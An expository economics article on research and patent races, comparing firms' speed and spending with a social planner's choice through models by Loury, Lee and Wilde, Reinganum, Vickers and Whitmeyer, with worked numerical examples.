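# Do competitive research races bring technological breakthroughs earlier than is best for society?

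## What it means for a discovery to come too early

In a research race, several firms spend money to reach the same discovery, and the first to reach it gains more than the others. The standard example is a race for a patent. Economists have asked for more than fifty years whether such races bring discoveries sooner than is best for society. The easiest way to see why they might is to consider a timeline with two firms.

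Suppose a rival will make a discovery in twelve months, and a firm can make it in eleven by spending an extra 50 million dollars. The discovery will yield benefits of 50 million dollars a year forever, and whoever makes it first collects all of them. Economists compare sums that arrive at different dates by discounting, which means counting a later sum for less than an equal sum today. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the benefits are worth 1 billion dollars on the day they start. So the firm spends 50 million to gain 1 billion. But society would have had the discovery a month later anyway, so the extra 50 million buys it only one more month of use, worth about 4.2 million.

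The other 996 million or so is money that the rival would have had. Business stealing is the term for a private gain of this kind, one that is only a transfer from a competitor. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, use it for ordinary product markets, where a new entrant's sales come partly at the expense of the firms already there, so that entry looks better to the entrant than it is for society. In one of their examples three firms would be best and seven enter. (They warn that the head count exaggerates the damage: the loss there is about 8 percent of the value that the market could have produced.)

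If the firm has no rival and keeps only a tenth of the benefits, making the discovery a month earlier is still worth 4.2 million to society but only 420,000 to the firm. If gaining that month costs 2 million, the firm will not pay for it, and the discovery comes later than it should. With an even smaller share of the benefits, perhaps nobody does the research at all.

A discovery's capture share is the part of its social value that the discoverer receives. The rest includes gains to customers who pay less than the product is worth to them, and spillovers, which are benefits that others receive from a firm's research without paying for it. Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002), in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, give an illustration in which a patent-holder who must charge every customer the same price gets at most half of the social benefit, even if the patent never expires. The share can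 be far smaller for ideas without patents. Stiglitz (2008), in *Economic Foundations of Intellectual Property Rights*, gives the example of Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, which had no patent. He attributes the general problem to the fact that one person's use of knowledge leaves no less of it for others.

A single inequality covers both forces. Write $\gamma$ for the capture share, $r$ for the discount rate and $\Delta$ for the time by which winning brings the discovery forward. As a fraction of the discovery's full value, the winner receives $\gamma$ and society gains $1-e^{-r\Delta}$. The firm's motive to win is therefore too strong whenever

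$$\gamma > 1-e^{-r\Delta}.$$

With a discount rate of 5 percent and a rival one month behind, the right-hand side is 0.4 percent, so even a firm that captures very little of the discovery's value will overspend. With a rival ten years behind, it is 39 percent, and many real discoverers might capture less than that. With no rival, the firm gains only its share of the value of having the discovery sooner, so its incentive to hurry is too weak unless it captures all of that value.

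### When the date is a matter of chance

Firms rarely know when a rival will finish, so most models of research races use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In the version that *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) describes, each firm makes one investment at the start, which sets a constant hazard. A larger investment gives a higher hazard, with diminishing returns. A firm with constant hazard $h$ succeeds by date $t$ with probability $1-e^{-ht}$, and its expected wait is $1/h$. For example, a firm with a hazard of 0.2 a year has an expected wait of five years, with an 18 percent chance of success in the first year and a 63 percent chance within five. The hazards of independent labs add up, and each lab's chance of being first is its share of the total.

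In an invented example, each lab costs 32 million dollars to set up and has a hazard of 0.2 a year. The discovery is worth 1 billion dollars to society when it is made, the winner captures 10 percent of that, and the discount rate $r$ is again 5 percent. With total hazard $H$, the prospect of the discovery is worth today $H/(H+r)$ of its full value. The table shows what each additional lab contributes, in millions of dollars, before subtracting its set-up cost.

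| Number of labs | Expected wait | Gain to society from the last lab | Gain to all firms together | Gain to the last lab itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 2 years 6 months | 89 | 9 | 44 |
| 3 | 1 year 8 months | 34 | 3 | 31 |
| 4 | 1 year 3 months | 18 | 2 | 24 |

The second lab enters because it expects 44 million, which is more than its cost of 32 million. A third lab would expect only 31 million, so it stays out. Two labs is therefore the equilibrium, meaning that no firm would gain by changing its own choice alone. Only 9 million of the second lab's 44 million is new money for the firms as a group, and the other 35 million or so is money the first lab loses.

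### Three benchmarks

Whether a discovery comes too early depends on the benchmark. The usual one is the planner, an imagined decision-maker who sets every firm's research to maximise total social value. In the table, the planner runs three labs, since the third adds 34 million for a cost of 32 million. The joint-profit benchmark is the choice that maximises the firms' combined payoff, leaving out consumers and third parties. Under this benchmark there is one lab, because the second adds only 9 million to the firms' total. The race has two labs, so it is faster than is best for the firms but slower than is best for society as a whole.

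Both verdicts depend on the capture share. Raising it from 10 to 50 percent doesn't change the discovery's social value, so the planner still runs three labs and expects to wait twenty months. But under free entry, labs now keep joining until there are fifteen, and the expected wait falls to four months. Free entry leads to three labs only when the capture share is between about 10 and 14 percent.

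Theoretical work often uses another benchmark, the symmetric planner, partly because it makes the mathematics manageable. This planner must give every firm the same research plan and cannot close individual firms or pool them. In the example of the fifteen labs, the ordinary planner closes twelve. If each firm can only run a lab or not run one, the symmetric planner must choose between fifteen labs and none, and fifteen is better. The race is therefore going at the right speed by the symmetric planner's standard, even though it is far too fast by the ordinary planner's.

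Whether a discovery comes too early depends as much on what the imagined planner counts as on what the planner can do. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) explains that a private firm values winning the full prize, while the planner values only the acceleration over what the rivals would have achieved anyway. His symmetric planner, though, maximises the firms' average payoff, which is the discounted prize divided by the number of firms, less each firm's research cost. In his model, this is equivalent to maximising joint profit under a common plan. That does no harm if the prize equals the whole social value of the discovery. If the winner captures only a tenth of that value, proving that firms move faster than this planner would like does not settle whether they move too fast for society. The two labs in the table move faster than this planner would like, but not too fast for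 society.

Other authors give the planner different powers. Mankiw and Whinston let it fix the number of firms but not what the firms do once they are in the market. Judd and colleagues let it set the prize and the stage of development at which a firm wins the patent. In their model, a planner who maximises social surplus, which includes the firms' profits, commonly chooses short races with large prizes, while one who maximises only consumer surplus chooses long races with smaller prizes.

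### Earlier, too early, and too expensive

Arguments about research races often confuse whether competition brings a discovery earlier with whether it brings the discovery too early. In the table, two labs halve the expected wait of a single firm. This is not evidence that the discovery comes too early, because a single firm with a low capture share is too slow, and two labs are still slower than the planner's three. Adding a rival also does not always help. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage project in which a firm may conceal its solution to the first stage and may give up. The paper finds that society sometimes does better to assign the project to one firm, judged by the chance that somebody finishes both stages.

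Whether a discovery comes earlier than the planner would choose is a separate question from whether firms spend more than they need to reach that date. If fifteen labs each add a full 0.2 to the total hazard, they reach an expected wait of four months at the lowest cost the technology allows, but a wait that short is not worth what it costs. If instead two labs run identical experiments and would succeed on the same day, the second lab's whole budget is wasted because it does not bring the date forward, even if that date is exactly the one the planner would choose.

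Real races presumably contain some of each. The amount of duplication depends on how similar the firms' approaches are. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, cites the economist Suzanne Scotchmer's point that when inventors have different ideas for solving a problem, a race can raise the chance that one of them works. Judd and colleagues add that a race can also lead firms to time their effort badly. If the patent comes early in development, firms rush to win it and the winner then takes the remaining steps slowly. Shapiro, in *Prior User Rights*, remarks that socially excessive research spending occurs "in many models of patent races". That alone does not show whether the discoveries in those models arrive too soon, cost too much for the date when they arrive, or both.

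### Where the question came from

Until about 1970, economists worried mostly that inventors invest too little because they capture too little of the value they create. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) argued that the profit from knowing something before other people do pushes the other way, and called it a "hitherto unrecognized force".

His clearest example involves no invention. Each person in a community owns 100 units of corn now and will own 200 next year if conditions are good or 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn but cannot produce or store any. One person learns privately that conditions will be good. He sells his claims on bad-year corn, which only he knows are worthless, for 40 units of present corn, and uses those to buy claims on another 133 units of good-year corn. If everyone learns the news at once instead, prices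 adjust and people end up with exactly what they had, because they all started with the same holdings and tastes. The news is therefore worth nothing to the community as a whole, although each member would pay a good deal to be the only one who had it. When production is possible, public news has some social value because people can redirect their investments, but the private value of early and exclusive knowledge is still much larger.

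Hirshleifer called this kind of information foreknowledge. The weather will eventually reveal it, whatever anyone does. Discovery is different because a property of nature stays hidden until someone finds it. For one firm in a race, however, the difference is smaller. In the eleven-month example, the rival will make the discovery anyway, just as the weather will reveal itself, and the firm is paying to have the knowledge first.

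Hirshleifer's main example of discovery was Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, largely without success, to enforce the patent. Hirshleifer observed that Whitney could also have profited by speculating, because he knew before anyone else that the machine would shift the price of cotton, the value of the land that grew it and the prospects of firms that stored and shipped it. Hirshleifer called such gains pecuniary effects, which are transfers of wealth that follow from changes in prices, as opposed to technological effects, which are real improvements in what people can produce. He saw no necessary relation between the sizes of the two effects. A horse race that costs 100 dollars to stage may yield 5 dollars' worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest, but the owners will stage it anyway if several of them are each convinced they will win.

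Hirshleifer's conclusion was more modest than the examples suggest. He claimed only that economists could no longer take underinvestment in invention for granted. Speculative profits might be more than enough to reward invention, but they might also fall well short, because an inventor has limited wealth to speculate with, may find it hard to sell a secret without giving it away, and cannot insure against everything else that moves the price of cotton.

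The paper also has no rivals trying to invent the same thing, and the inventor's extra gain comes from trading on a secret. Yoram Barzel had already considered competing innovators in 1968, for the case in which they can choose when to innovate. In the models of chance discovery, several firms pursue one prize, and the question is how much each will spend. Belleflamme traces these models to Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and to Tom Lee and Louis Wilde a year later.

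## How much rival firms spend when discovery is a matter of chance

In the earlier table, every lab was the same size and only the number of labs varied. Loury also let each firm choose how much to spend, so it could respond to a rival by speeding up or slowing down. Each of $n$ identical firms pays an amount $x$ at the start for a constant hazard $h(x)$ of making the discovery. The firms' luck is independent, and spending has diminishing returns beyond some level. The first firm to succeed takes the prize, and the others lose what they spent.

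The winner receives $\gamma V$, where $V$ is the social value of the discovery on the day it is made and $\gamma$ is the capture share. Loury left out any gap between private and social value, which amounts to setting $\gamma=1$.

### What the firm counts and what the planner counts

Take one firm, and let $a$ be the combined hazard of its rivals. The probability that nobody has succeeded by date $t$ is $e^{-(a+h)t}$, and the firm's chance of succeeding in the next short interval $dt$ is $h\,dt$. Discounting the prize and adding up over all dates, the firm expects

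$$\int_0^\infty \gamma V h\,e^{-(r+a+h)t}\,dt-x=\frac{\gamma V h(x)}{r+a+h(x)}-x.$$

It keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, and it takes $a$ as given. Identical firms end up with identical hazards, so $a=(n-1)h$, and the equilibrium satisfies

$$\gamma V\,h'(x)\,\frac{r+(n-1)h}{(r+nh)^2}=1,$$

where $h'(x)$ is the hazard that one more dollar buys.

The planner does not care which firm wins. It receives the full value $V$, has the total hazard $nh$ at its disposal and pays all $n$ bills, so it maximises $Vnh/(r+nh)-nx$. Its condition is

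$$V\,h'(x)\,\frac{r}{(r+nh)^2}=1.$$

The only difference is that the firm has $\gamma\,[r+(n-1)h]$ where the planner has $r$. The added $(n-1)h$, the rate at which its rivals would otherwise win, is the business-stealing motive, and $\gamma$ pulls the other way. For a fixed number of firms, the race is therefore faster than the planner would choose exactly when

$$\gamma>\frac{r}{r+(n-1)h},$$

with $h$ set at the planner's hazard per firm. ("Exactly" relies on diminishing returns throughout. The left side of the firm's condition then falls steadily as $x$ rises, so there is only one symmetric equilibrium, and the inequality settles which side of the planner's choice it lies on.)

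This is the earlier rule, $\gamma>1-e^{-r\Delta}$, except that $\Delta$, the wait for the first of $n-1$ rivals to make the discovery, is now random. The average of $1-e^{-r\Delta}$ is $r/(r+(n-1)h)$.

### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs are competing for a discovery worth 100 million dollars to society, the annual discount rate is 5 percent, and a lab that spends $x$ million dollars has a hazard of $0.05\sqrt{x}$ per year. Working alone, a lab that spends 1 million would expect to wait twenty years for the discovery, and a lab that spends 4 million would expect to wait ten.

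The planner gives each lab 4 million. At that level, the last million adds $0.025/\sqrt{4}=0.0125$ to the hazard, so the numerator of the planner's condition is $100\times0.0125\times0.05=0.0625$, which equals the denominator, $(0.05+0.2)^2$. The total hazard is 0.2 a year, so the expected wait is five years. The prospect of the discovery is worth 80 million today, which leaves society 72 million after research costs of 8 million. The threshold capture share is $0.05/(0.05+0.1)$, or one third.

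| Two labs, sums in millions | Spending per lab | Expected wait | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 4.0 | 5.0 years | 72 |
| Race, full capture | 12.3 | 2.9 years | 63 |
| Race, capture share of one third | 4.0 | 5.0 years | 72 |
| Race, capture share of one tenth | 1.1 | 9.4 years | 66 |
| Planner, social value only 25 | 1.3 | 8.7 years | 15 |
| Race, social value 25 but prize 100 | 12.3 | 2.9 years | −3 |

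When the winner keeps the discovery's full value, the two firms spend three times what the planner would. This brings the discovery forward by about two years and raises its present value from 80 to 87.5 million, but it also raises the cost of research from 8 to almost 25 million. When the winner keeps only a tenth of the value, the firms are too slow. In this example the slow race does less damage than the fast one, because the firms spend less while society waits.

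The last two rows describe a discovery that harms third parties. The winner still gets 100 million, but the harm reduces the social value to 25 million, so the capture share is effectively 4. No threshold can exceed 1, so research goes too fast however many firms take part, even if there is only one. With two firms racing, society is about 3 million worse off than with no research.

The threshold also depends on the value of the discovery and the number of labs. If the two-lab discovery is worth 1 billion instead of 100 million, the planner wants a much faster search, each firm has more to lose to its rival, and the threshold falls from 33 to about 18 percent. With four labs and the original 100 million, it is about 20 percent. So a capture share that would make a small project too slow can make a larger project, or one with more labs, too fast. Whether real capture shares lie above or below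 such figures has to be measured.

### Paying at the start or paying until someone wins

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, kept most of this set-up but changed how firms pay. Their firms choose a rate of spending, $x$ a year, and stop paying as soon as anyone succeeds. There may also be a fixed cost $F$ at the start. A firm then expects

$$\frac{\gamma V h(x)-x}{r+a+h(x)}-F.$$

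The change reverses one of Loury's main results. In his version, once there are at least two firms, an added rival makes each firm spend less, but in Lee and Wilde's version it makes each firm spend more.

With an up-front payment, a firm's marginal gain from raising its own hazard $h$ is $\gamma V(r+a)/(r+a+h)^2$. A rise in the rivals' hazard $a$ lowers this gain whenever $h<r+a$, which always holds in a symmetric race between two or more firms. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum 1982) explains that a new rival reduces the firm's chance of winning but doesn't change its cost, which it has already paid. When firms pay as they go, a new rival also lowers the firm's expected cost, because the race will end sooner.

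Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, rearranges the pay-as-you-go condition in a way that makes the reversal easier to see. Let $W$ be the value of being in the race, which is the fraction above before subtracting $F$. The firm's condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{h'(x)}=\gamma V-W.$$

The left side is the cost of one more unit of hazard. The right side is the gain from winning, which is the prize minus the value of still being in the race, since the winner gives that up. A new rival lowers the value of being in the race, so the gain from winning rises and the firm spends more on research.

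The next table shows both versions for the two-lab example and similar cases, assuming full capture and no fixed cost. In the columns for firms that pay as they go, spending $x$ million a year gives a hazard of $0.05\sqrt{x}$.

| Number of firms | Paid at the start, per firm | Expected wait | Paid per year, per firm | Expected wait | Present value of a firm's yearly payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
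| 1 | 9.3 | 6.6 years | 2.1 | 13.8 years | 17.2 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 2.9 years | 3.6 | 5.3 years | 14.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.1 years | 4.3 | 3.2 years | 12.0 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 1.7 years | 4.8 | 2.3 years | 9.8 |

In Loury's version, the first rival does raise spending, from 9.3 to 12.3 million. A firm with no rivals has a hazard well above the discount rate, so the condition $h<r+a$ fails until a real competitor enters. Each later entrant makes the other firms spend less.

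Vickers warns against reading too much into the contrast, since one version measures spending as a lump sum and the other as a rate. The last column supports his warning. As rivals enter, each firm spends faster but for a shorter time, and its expected total spending here falls, which makes the two versions more alike than they first appear.

Total speed rises with the number of firms in both versions, but each result needs a stability condition. Write $\hat{x}(a)$ for the spending that is best for a firm when its rivals' combined hazard is $a$. In Loury's version, the condition is that when one firm raises its spending by a dollar, each of the others cuts its own by less than a dollar, or $h'(x)\,\hat{x}'(a)>-1$. Otherwise the other firms' cuts could more than offset what a new firm adds. The condition always holds with diminishing returns. In Lee and Wilde's version, firms respond to faster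 rivals by speeding up, so spending could keep escalating. The condition is that when all of a firm's rivals raise their spending by a dollar, the firm raises its own by less than a dollar, or $(n-1)\,h'(x)\,\hat{x}'(a)<1$.

For the question of whether discovery comes too early, the payment scheme changes the threshold but not the basic conflict. In the pay-as-you-go example with two firms, the planner would spend 1.3 million a year per lab and expect to wait 8.6 years, against 5.3 in the race. The threshold becomes

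$$\gamma>\frac{r+(n-1)x/V}{r+(n-1)h},$$

with $x$ and $h$ again at the planner's choice, and it works out at about 59 percent. Without the added term in the numerator it would be 46 percent. The term is there because a firm that succeeds also puts an end to its rivals' research bills. That is a real saving for society, and the firm takes no account of it.

It is hard to say whether it is more realistic to assume that firms pay for research upfront or as they go. Reinganum prefers the second assumption, since firms can and would stop spending once a rival has the patent. But the cost of a laboratory building is sunk whoever wins. Vickers tried combining the two by assuming that firms buy equipment at the outset and pay researchers until the race ends. Even after some simplifying assumptions, he could not say whether a new rival would make each firm do more or less research. For a real industry,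 the answer presumably depends on how much of the budget goes on salaries.

### When anyone may enter

So far the number of firms has been fixed. If firms can enter freely and returns diminish from the first dollar, every firm in Loury's model expects a profit however many rivals it has, so firms keep entering without limit. The planner would also want ever more and ever smaller labs, so comparing the market's number of firms with the planner's makes little sense. A useful comparison requires larger labs to be more efficient up to some size, and the simplest way to get this is to assume a set-up cost.

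In the earlier case, firms pay at the start. If each lab also costs 4 million to open before it does any research, it gets the most hazard per dollar by spending another 4 million on research, for a total of 8 million and a hazard of 0.1. The planner opens two such labs and again expects to wait five years. Society's net gain is 64 million.

With full capture and free entry, twelve labs open. Each expects a profit of about 0.3 million, but if a thirteenth joined, each would expect a small loss. The expected wait falls to just over ten months. Together the labs spend 92 million pursuing a discovery whose present value, at that speed, is 96 million, so nearly all of the 64 million is lost.

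Loury found that each firm spends more than the planner would want given the number of firms, and that too many firms enter. He also found that with free entry each lab stays below its most efficient size, which he called excess capacity. In the example, each lab spends 3.7 million on research instead of 4 million. This inefficiency is trivial, because labs of the most efficient size would reach the same total hazard and save less than 0.1 million. Almost all of the loss comes from spending more to speed up the discovery than the extra speed is worth.

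Lee and Wilde report that excess capacity, like the fall in each firm's effort, depends on firms paying up front. When firms pay as they go, free entry leaves each one larger than its most efficient size. A given number of firms still spends too much, and too many firms still enter. These two results matter most here, and both still assume full capture.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, analysed the same kind of race but simplified it by assuming that each firm ignores its own effect on the total hazard. Under free entry, every lab then has the efficient size, and only the number of labs can be inefficient. They conclude, more cautiously than Loury, that competition in research speeds up innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level". Vickers likewise describes it as ambiguous whether the market has more labs than a planner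 would choose.

The capture share is one source of the ambiguity. Suppose a lab of efficient size costs $k$ and has hazard $h$. Firms enter until the last one breaks even, at $\gamma Vh/(r+nh)=k$. The planner adds labs until the last one is just worth its cost, at $Vhr/(r+nh)^2=k$. Dividing one by the other, free entry brings too many labs whenever

$$\gamma>\frac{r}{r+nh},$$

with $nh$ the planner's total hazard. This is the earlier threshold with $n$ rivals in place of $n-1$, because a potential entrant faces all the labs that are already open. In the example it is 20 percent. With full capture twelve labs enter, exactly as before, and this time the surplus is zero. At 20 percent two labs enter, which is what the planner wants. At 10 percent a single lab of that size would expect to earn 6.7 million on an outlay of 8 million, so nobody opens one.

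The entry threshold (20 percent) is lower than the threshold for a fixed pair of labs (33 percent). Between 20 and 33 percent, two labs would spend too little if a rule kept others out, but too many labs would open without the rule.

### When firms can change their effort

In both versions each firm settles on a level of spending at the start and never revisits it. Reinganum let firms change their effort from moment to moment, depending on the date and on how much each of them has learned so far. Her firms accumulate knowledge, at a cost that rises with the square of the rate at which they acquire it, and any given amount of knowledge yields success with some probability. The race has a deadline, which she calls Doomsday and which can also stand for the date when firms conclude that the thing cannot be done. (A paper of hers from 1981 treats the case in which research findings are open to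 all.)

In equilibrium with perfect patents, each firm's effort depends only on the date, not on what any firm has learned, and it rises over time. Adding a rival raises every firm's effort at every date before the deadline, so discovery comes sooner both because there are more firms and because each works harder. This agrees with Lee and Wilde's result rather than Loury's because, in this model too, firms stop spending when the race ends. If losers can imitate the winner, however, adding rivals may have the opposite effect.

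Vickers shows that the rising effort in Reinganum's model is an artefact of its assumptions. Reinganum discounts research costs but keeps the present value of the prize the same no matter when a firm wins it. In current money, the prize therefore grows at the rate of interest, and firms try harder for a bigger prize. With unlimited entry, each firm's effort grows at exactly the interest rate, which at 5 percent means doubling about every fourteen years. The deadline also pushes effort up.

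Vickers discounted the prize like everything else and moved the deadline to infinity. Effort then becomes constant and matches the level in Lee and Wilde's much simpler model. Until one of them succeeds, the firms face the same prize, rivals and odds as on the first day, so they keep making the same choice.

### What these models take for granted

That last argument works only because past research is assumed not to affect the chance of success. With a constant hazard, a lab that has worked on a problem for ten years is no more likely to solve it tomorrow than one that began this morning with the same budget. Reinganum interprets this as extreme ignorance, in which each new piece of knowledge is as likely as any other to be the one that works. The assumption might suit testing compounds more or less at random, but it poorly describes an engineering project with milestones, where one firm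 can see that it has fallen behind. Vickers says of such models that, strictly, "they are not models of races". Later models let past research matter, and in some of them a firm that falls slightly behind nearly gives up, which can soon leave only one firm searching seriously.

The models also assume a single prize that goes entirely to the winner. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, measured how much this assumption matters in a pay-as-you-go race between two firms, with joint profit as the benchmark. When the loser gets nothing, the firms expect to wait 3 years, but a wait of about 5.9 years would maximize their joint profit. When the loser can copy the winner immediately and for free, so that both get the same payoff, the firms expect to wait about 6.9 years, but the best wait for them jointly is 3.9. The race is too fast when losing is worth less than still being in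 the race, because a firm's effort then hurts its rival, and too slow when losing is worth more, because the effort then helps the rival.

Research fields usually have more than one thing to find, and research often succeeds in steps. Too many firms can still enter when there are several possible discoveries. In *Dynamic Urn-Ball Discovery* (Luttmer, 2021), entrepreneurs search for new products among a limited stock of undiscovered ones, which works like a common pasture that too many people can use. Patents for whoever is first then lead to an inefficiently large variety of products. The standard result fits less well when research succeeds in steps. A bigger prize always speeds up a one-step race, but *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that when firms make breakthroughs along the way, very strong rewards for the final winner can discourage them from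 disclosing those breakthroughs, which slows everyone down.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the labs' luck is independent, which rules out pure duplication. If the two labs in the first example spent 4 million each on identical experiments, the expected wait would be ten years instead of five, and the surplus would fall from 72 million to about 59 million. A planner who could close labs would shut one and give the other 9.3 million, resulting in an expected wait of 6.6 years and a surplus of 66 million.

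Vickers worked out the cases in between, in which the firms' luck is partly correlated. As the correlation rises, fewer firms stay active, and the remaining firms try harder under some conditions but not others. He notes that when the correlation is perfect, the race is in many ways the same as one with no uncertainty.

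## When firms choose the whole spread of possible discovery dates

In the models so far, a firm chooses only its spending, which determines its chance of success. Research directors often also choose between approaches. One might be almost sure to work in eight to ten years, while another might work next year or never. Whitmeyer lets each firm choose any probability distribution over discovery dates, which may include some chance of never making the discovery. Each firm then draws its date independently of the others. The firm with the earliest date wins a prize worth 1 on the day of the discovery, and the others get nothing.

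Every distribution has a price, which the firm pays whether it wins or loses. Whitmeyer sets conditions on these prices rather than deriving them from a particular technology. They must be convex, which means that a distribution halfway between two others costs no more than the average of the two. Also, roughly, another percentage point of probability by a given deadline must cost at least as much for a firm whose probability is already higher. Early dates are expensive under this rule because a 10 percent chance of success in year five also adds ten points to the chance of success by every later deadline, and the price includes all of these additions.

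### Earlier by every date

Economists compare whole distributions using first-order stochastic dominance. By this test, one distribution of discovery dates is later than another if, at every date, the discovery is no more likely to have happened under the first than under the second. This is stricter than comparing averages. A project equally likely to finish in year 1 or year 29 takes 15 years on average, less than a project certain to take 16. But the first project isn't earlier by this test, because by year 16 the second is certain to be finished and the first has only a 50% chance of being finished.

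Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a given firm has made the discovery by date $t$ in an equilibrium where all firms choose the same plan, and let $G(t)$ be the same probability under the symmetric planner. Whitmeyer proves, as his Theorem 5.3, that

$$F(t)\ge G(t)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

Since the draws are independent, the probability that at least one of the $n$ firms has made the discovery by date $t$ is $1-(1-F(t))^n$. This probability increases with $F(t)$, so the same ordering holds for the date of the first discovery.

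Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) had already proved a narrower version of Whitmeyer's theorem in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. In their model, two firms choose from a ranked set of projects, where each project costs more than the one below it but has a distribution of results that dominates it. Both firms choose projects higher in the ranking than is efficient. Whitmeyer's theorem doesn't require projects to be ranked this way, and it covers any number of firms.

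### What the planner subtracts

Suppose one firm could be certain of making the discovery at date $t$, while its rivals follow a distribution $H$. It wins if no rival has finished by then, so it expects a prize of

$$e^{-rt}(1-H(t))^{n-1}.$$

The planner, as before, counts only the acceleration. Let $M$ be the date at which the first rival would finish. The planner subtracts the discounted value of the rivals' discovery in all the cases where it would have come after $t$, which leaves

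$$e^{-rt}(1-H(t))^{n-1}-\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-rM};\,M>t\right]=\int_t^\infty r e^{-rs}(1-H(s))^{n-1}\,ds.$$

The integral on the right adds up the value of having the discovery in each year after $t$, weighting each year by the probability that the rivals would still be without it.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that over some stretch of dates the planner gave each firm a higher chance of having succeeded than the race does. A firm that makes the discovery at a date in that stretch, instead of a moment later, gets the prize sooner, which is worth $re^{-rt}(1-F(t))^{n-1}$ per unit of time. It also avoids the risk that a rival wins during that moment. The planner counts only the first gain, which is worth $re^{-rt}(1-G(t))^{n-1}$ in the planner's solution. This is less than in the race, because the firm's rivals are more likely to have finished already by these dates.

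The firm could have raised its probabilities to the planner's level, and it chose not to. So its marginal cost must be at least as high as its marginal gain. The planner could have lowered the probabilities to the firm's level and also chose not to, so the planner's marginal cost must be no higher than the planner's marginal gain. Together these put the marginal cost higher in the race, where the probability of success is lower, and the assumption about costs rules that out. (Whitmeyer adds up the gains and costs over the whole stretch, since they need not line up date by date.)

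### An eleven-year gap

The size of the effect depends on the costs. In one example, two firms compete for a discovery worth 1 billion dollars on the day it arrives, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The present value of the cost of a discovery at date $t$ is $Ke^{-0.15t}$ billion dollars, with $K=e\approx2.718$. A discovery in ten years therefore costs 607 million dollars, one in twenty years 135 million and one in thirty years 30 million.

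Costs here are linear, so a plan that mixes several dates costs the average of what those dates cost. In effect, each firm picks a date by lottery and pays for it. The lottery keeps the firm unpredictable, because if its rival knew it would finish in year 20, the rival would aim for the day before and take the whole prize.

No date before year 10 can pay, because even a certain prize would be worth less than the research. After that, a firm must expect the same profit from every date it might choose, and here that profit is zero:

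$$e^{-0.05t}(1-F(t))=e\cdot e^{-0.15t},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-F(t)=e^{\,1-0.1t}\quad\text{for } t\ge10.$$

From year 10 onwards, each firm therefore has a constant hazard of discovery of 0.1 a year. Aiming for a slightly later date cuts both the cost and the expected prize by 15 percent a year. For the prize, 5 points come from discounting and 10 from the chance that the rival makes the discovery first. The two firms' hazards add up to 0.2 a year, so the first discovery comes on average five years after year 10, or 15 years from the start.

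The planner sets the value of having the discovery slightly sooner equal to the extra cost:

$$0.05\,e^{-0.05t}(1-G(t))=0.15\,e\cdot e^{-0.15t},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-G(t)=3e^{\,1-0.1t}.$$

The planner's distribution is the equilibrium distribution moved later by $\ln(3)/0.1$, or about 11 years. Under the planner, discovery becomes possible only in year 21, and the expected wait for the first discovery is about 26 years.

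Both solutions meet Whitmeyer's condition that every date in use yields the same net return and no unused date yields more. In the race, every date from year 10 onward nets zero, and every earlier date yields a loss. For the planner, substituting the formula for $G$ into the integral above gives $e\cdot e^{-0.15t}$, which equals the cost, so every date from year 21 onward also nets zero. Before year 21, waiting saves more in research costs than it loses in benefits.

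A firm in the race that draws year 20 pays 135 million for a 37 percent chance at a prize worth 368 million today, and that chance is also worth 135 million. But 90 million of that is the value of the discovery the rival would have made later, so the spending adds only 45 million in value for society. Over all dates, the race produces a discovery with an average present value of 485 million, and the two firms together spend the same amount, leaving no surplus. The planner's discovery comes later and is worth only 280 million, but the research costs 93 million, which leaves a surplus of 187 million.

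### When haste makes further haste expensive

With linear costs, each additional percentage point in the probability of early success costs a firm the same amount. In real laboratories, each additional point probably costs more than the last, since they use the best staff and the most promising ideas first. Whitmeyer notes that when marginal costs rise with the probability of success, accelerating research makes further acceleration more expensive.

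If the marginal cost of a higher chance of success by any deadline starts where it did in the example and doubles as that chance goes from 0 to 1, the expected wait rises to 19.4 years in the race and 28.7 under the planner. Both waits are longer because research costs more. The race slows down more because its firms were choosing a higher chance of success by every date. The gap falls from 11 years to about 9, but the race is still faster, as the theorem implies.

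### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorem assumes a particular way of dividing the prize, independent and identical firms, and a planner with limited powers. The table shows the expected wait, in years, for the first discovery in variations of the linear-cost example.

| Version of the example | Race | Symmetric planner |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, winner takes the full value | 15.0 | 26.0 |
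| Three firms | 16.7 | 27.7 |
| Winner captures a tenth, the public gets the rest | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| Winner and loser share the full value equally | 32.9 | 26.0 |

The number of firms has no effect on the gap. Adding a third firm delays the first discovery, contrary to the result in the constant-hazard models. Each firm now has two rivals that might beat it to an early discovery, so it spends on early dates less often, and the third firm's research does not make up for this.

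If the prize is smaller than the discovery's social value, the race can bring the discovery too late instead of too early. Here, the discovery comes later than a planner who counts the full social value would choose if the winner captures less than a third of that value. If the winner captures a tenth, it comes 12 years too late. Dasgupta and Maskin list the gap between the prize and the social value among the distortions they deliberately set aside.

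Relaxing the winner-takes-all assumption can also reverse the result, as it did in Doraszelski's model. Suppose the two firms still collect the whole value between them, but the loser gets a fixed share on the day the winner succeeds. If that share is 40 percent, the firms choose the same dates as the planner, and with an even split they are about seven years too slow.

Spillovers between the research programmes themselves could also reverse the result, because a firm does not count the help it gives its rivals. Even the news that something works can help them. Dasgupta and Maskin quote an estimate, from a history of the transistor, that by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organisations could have built one just from knowing that it was possible.

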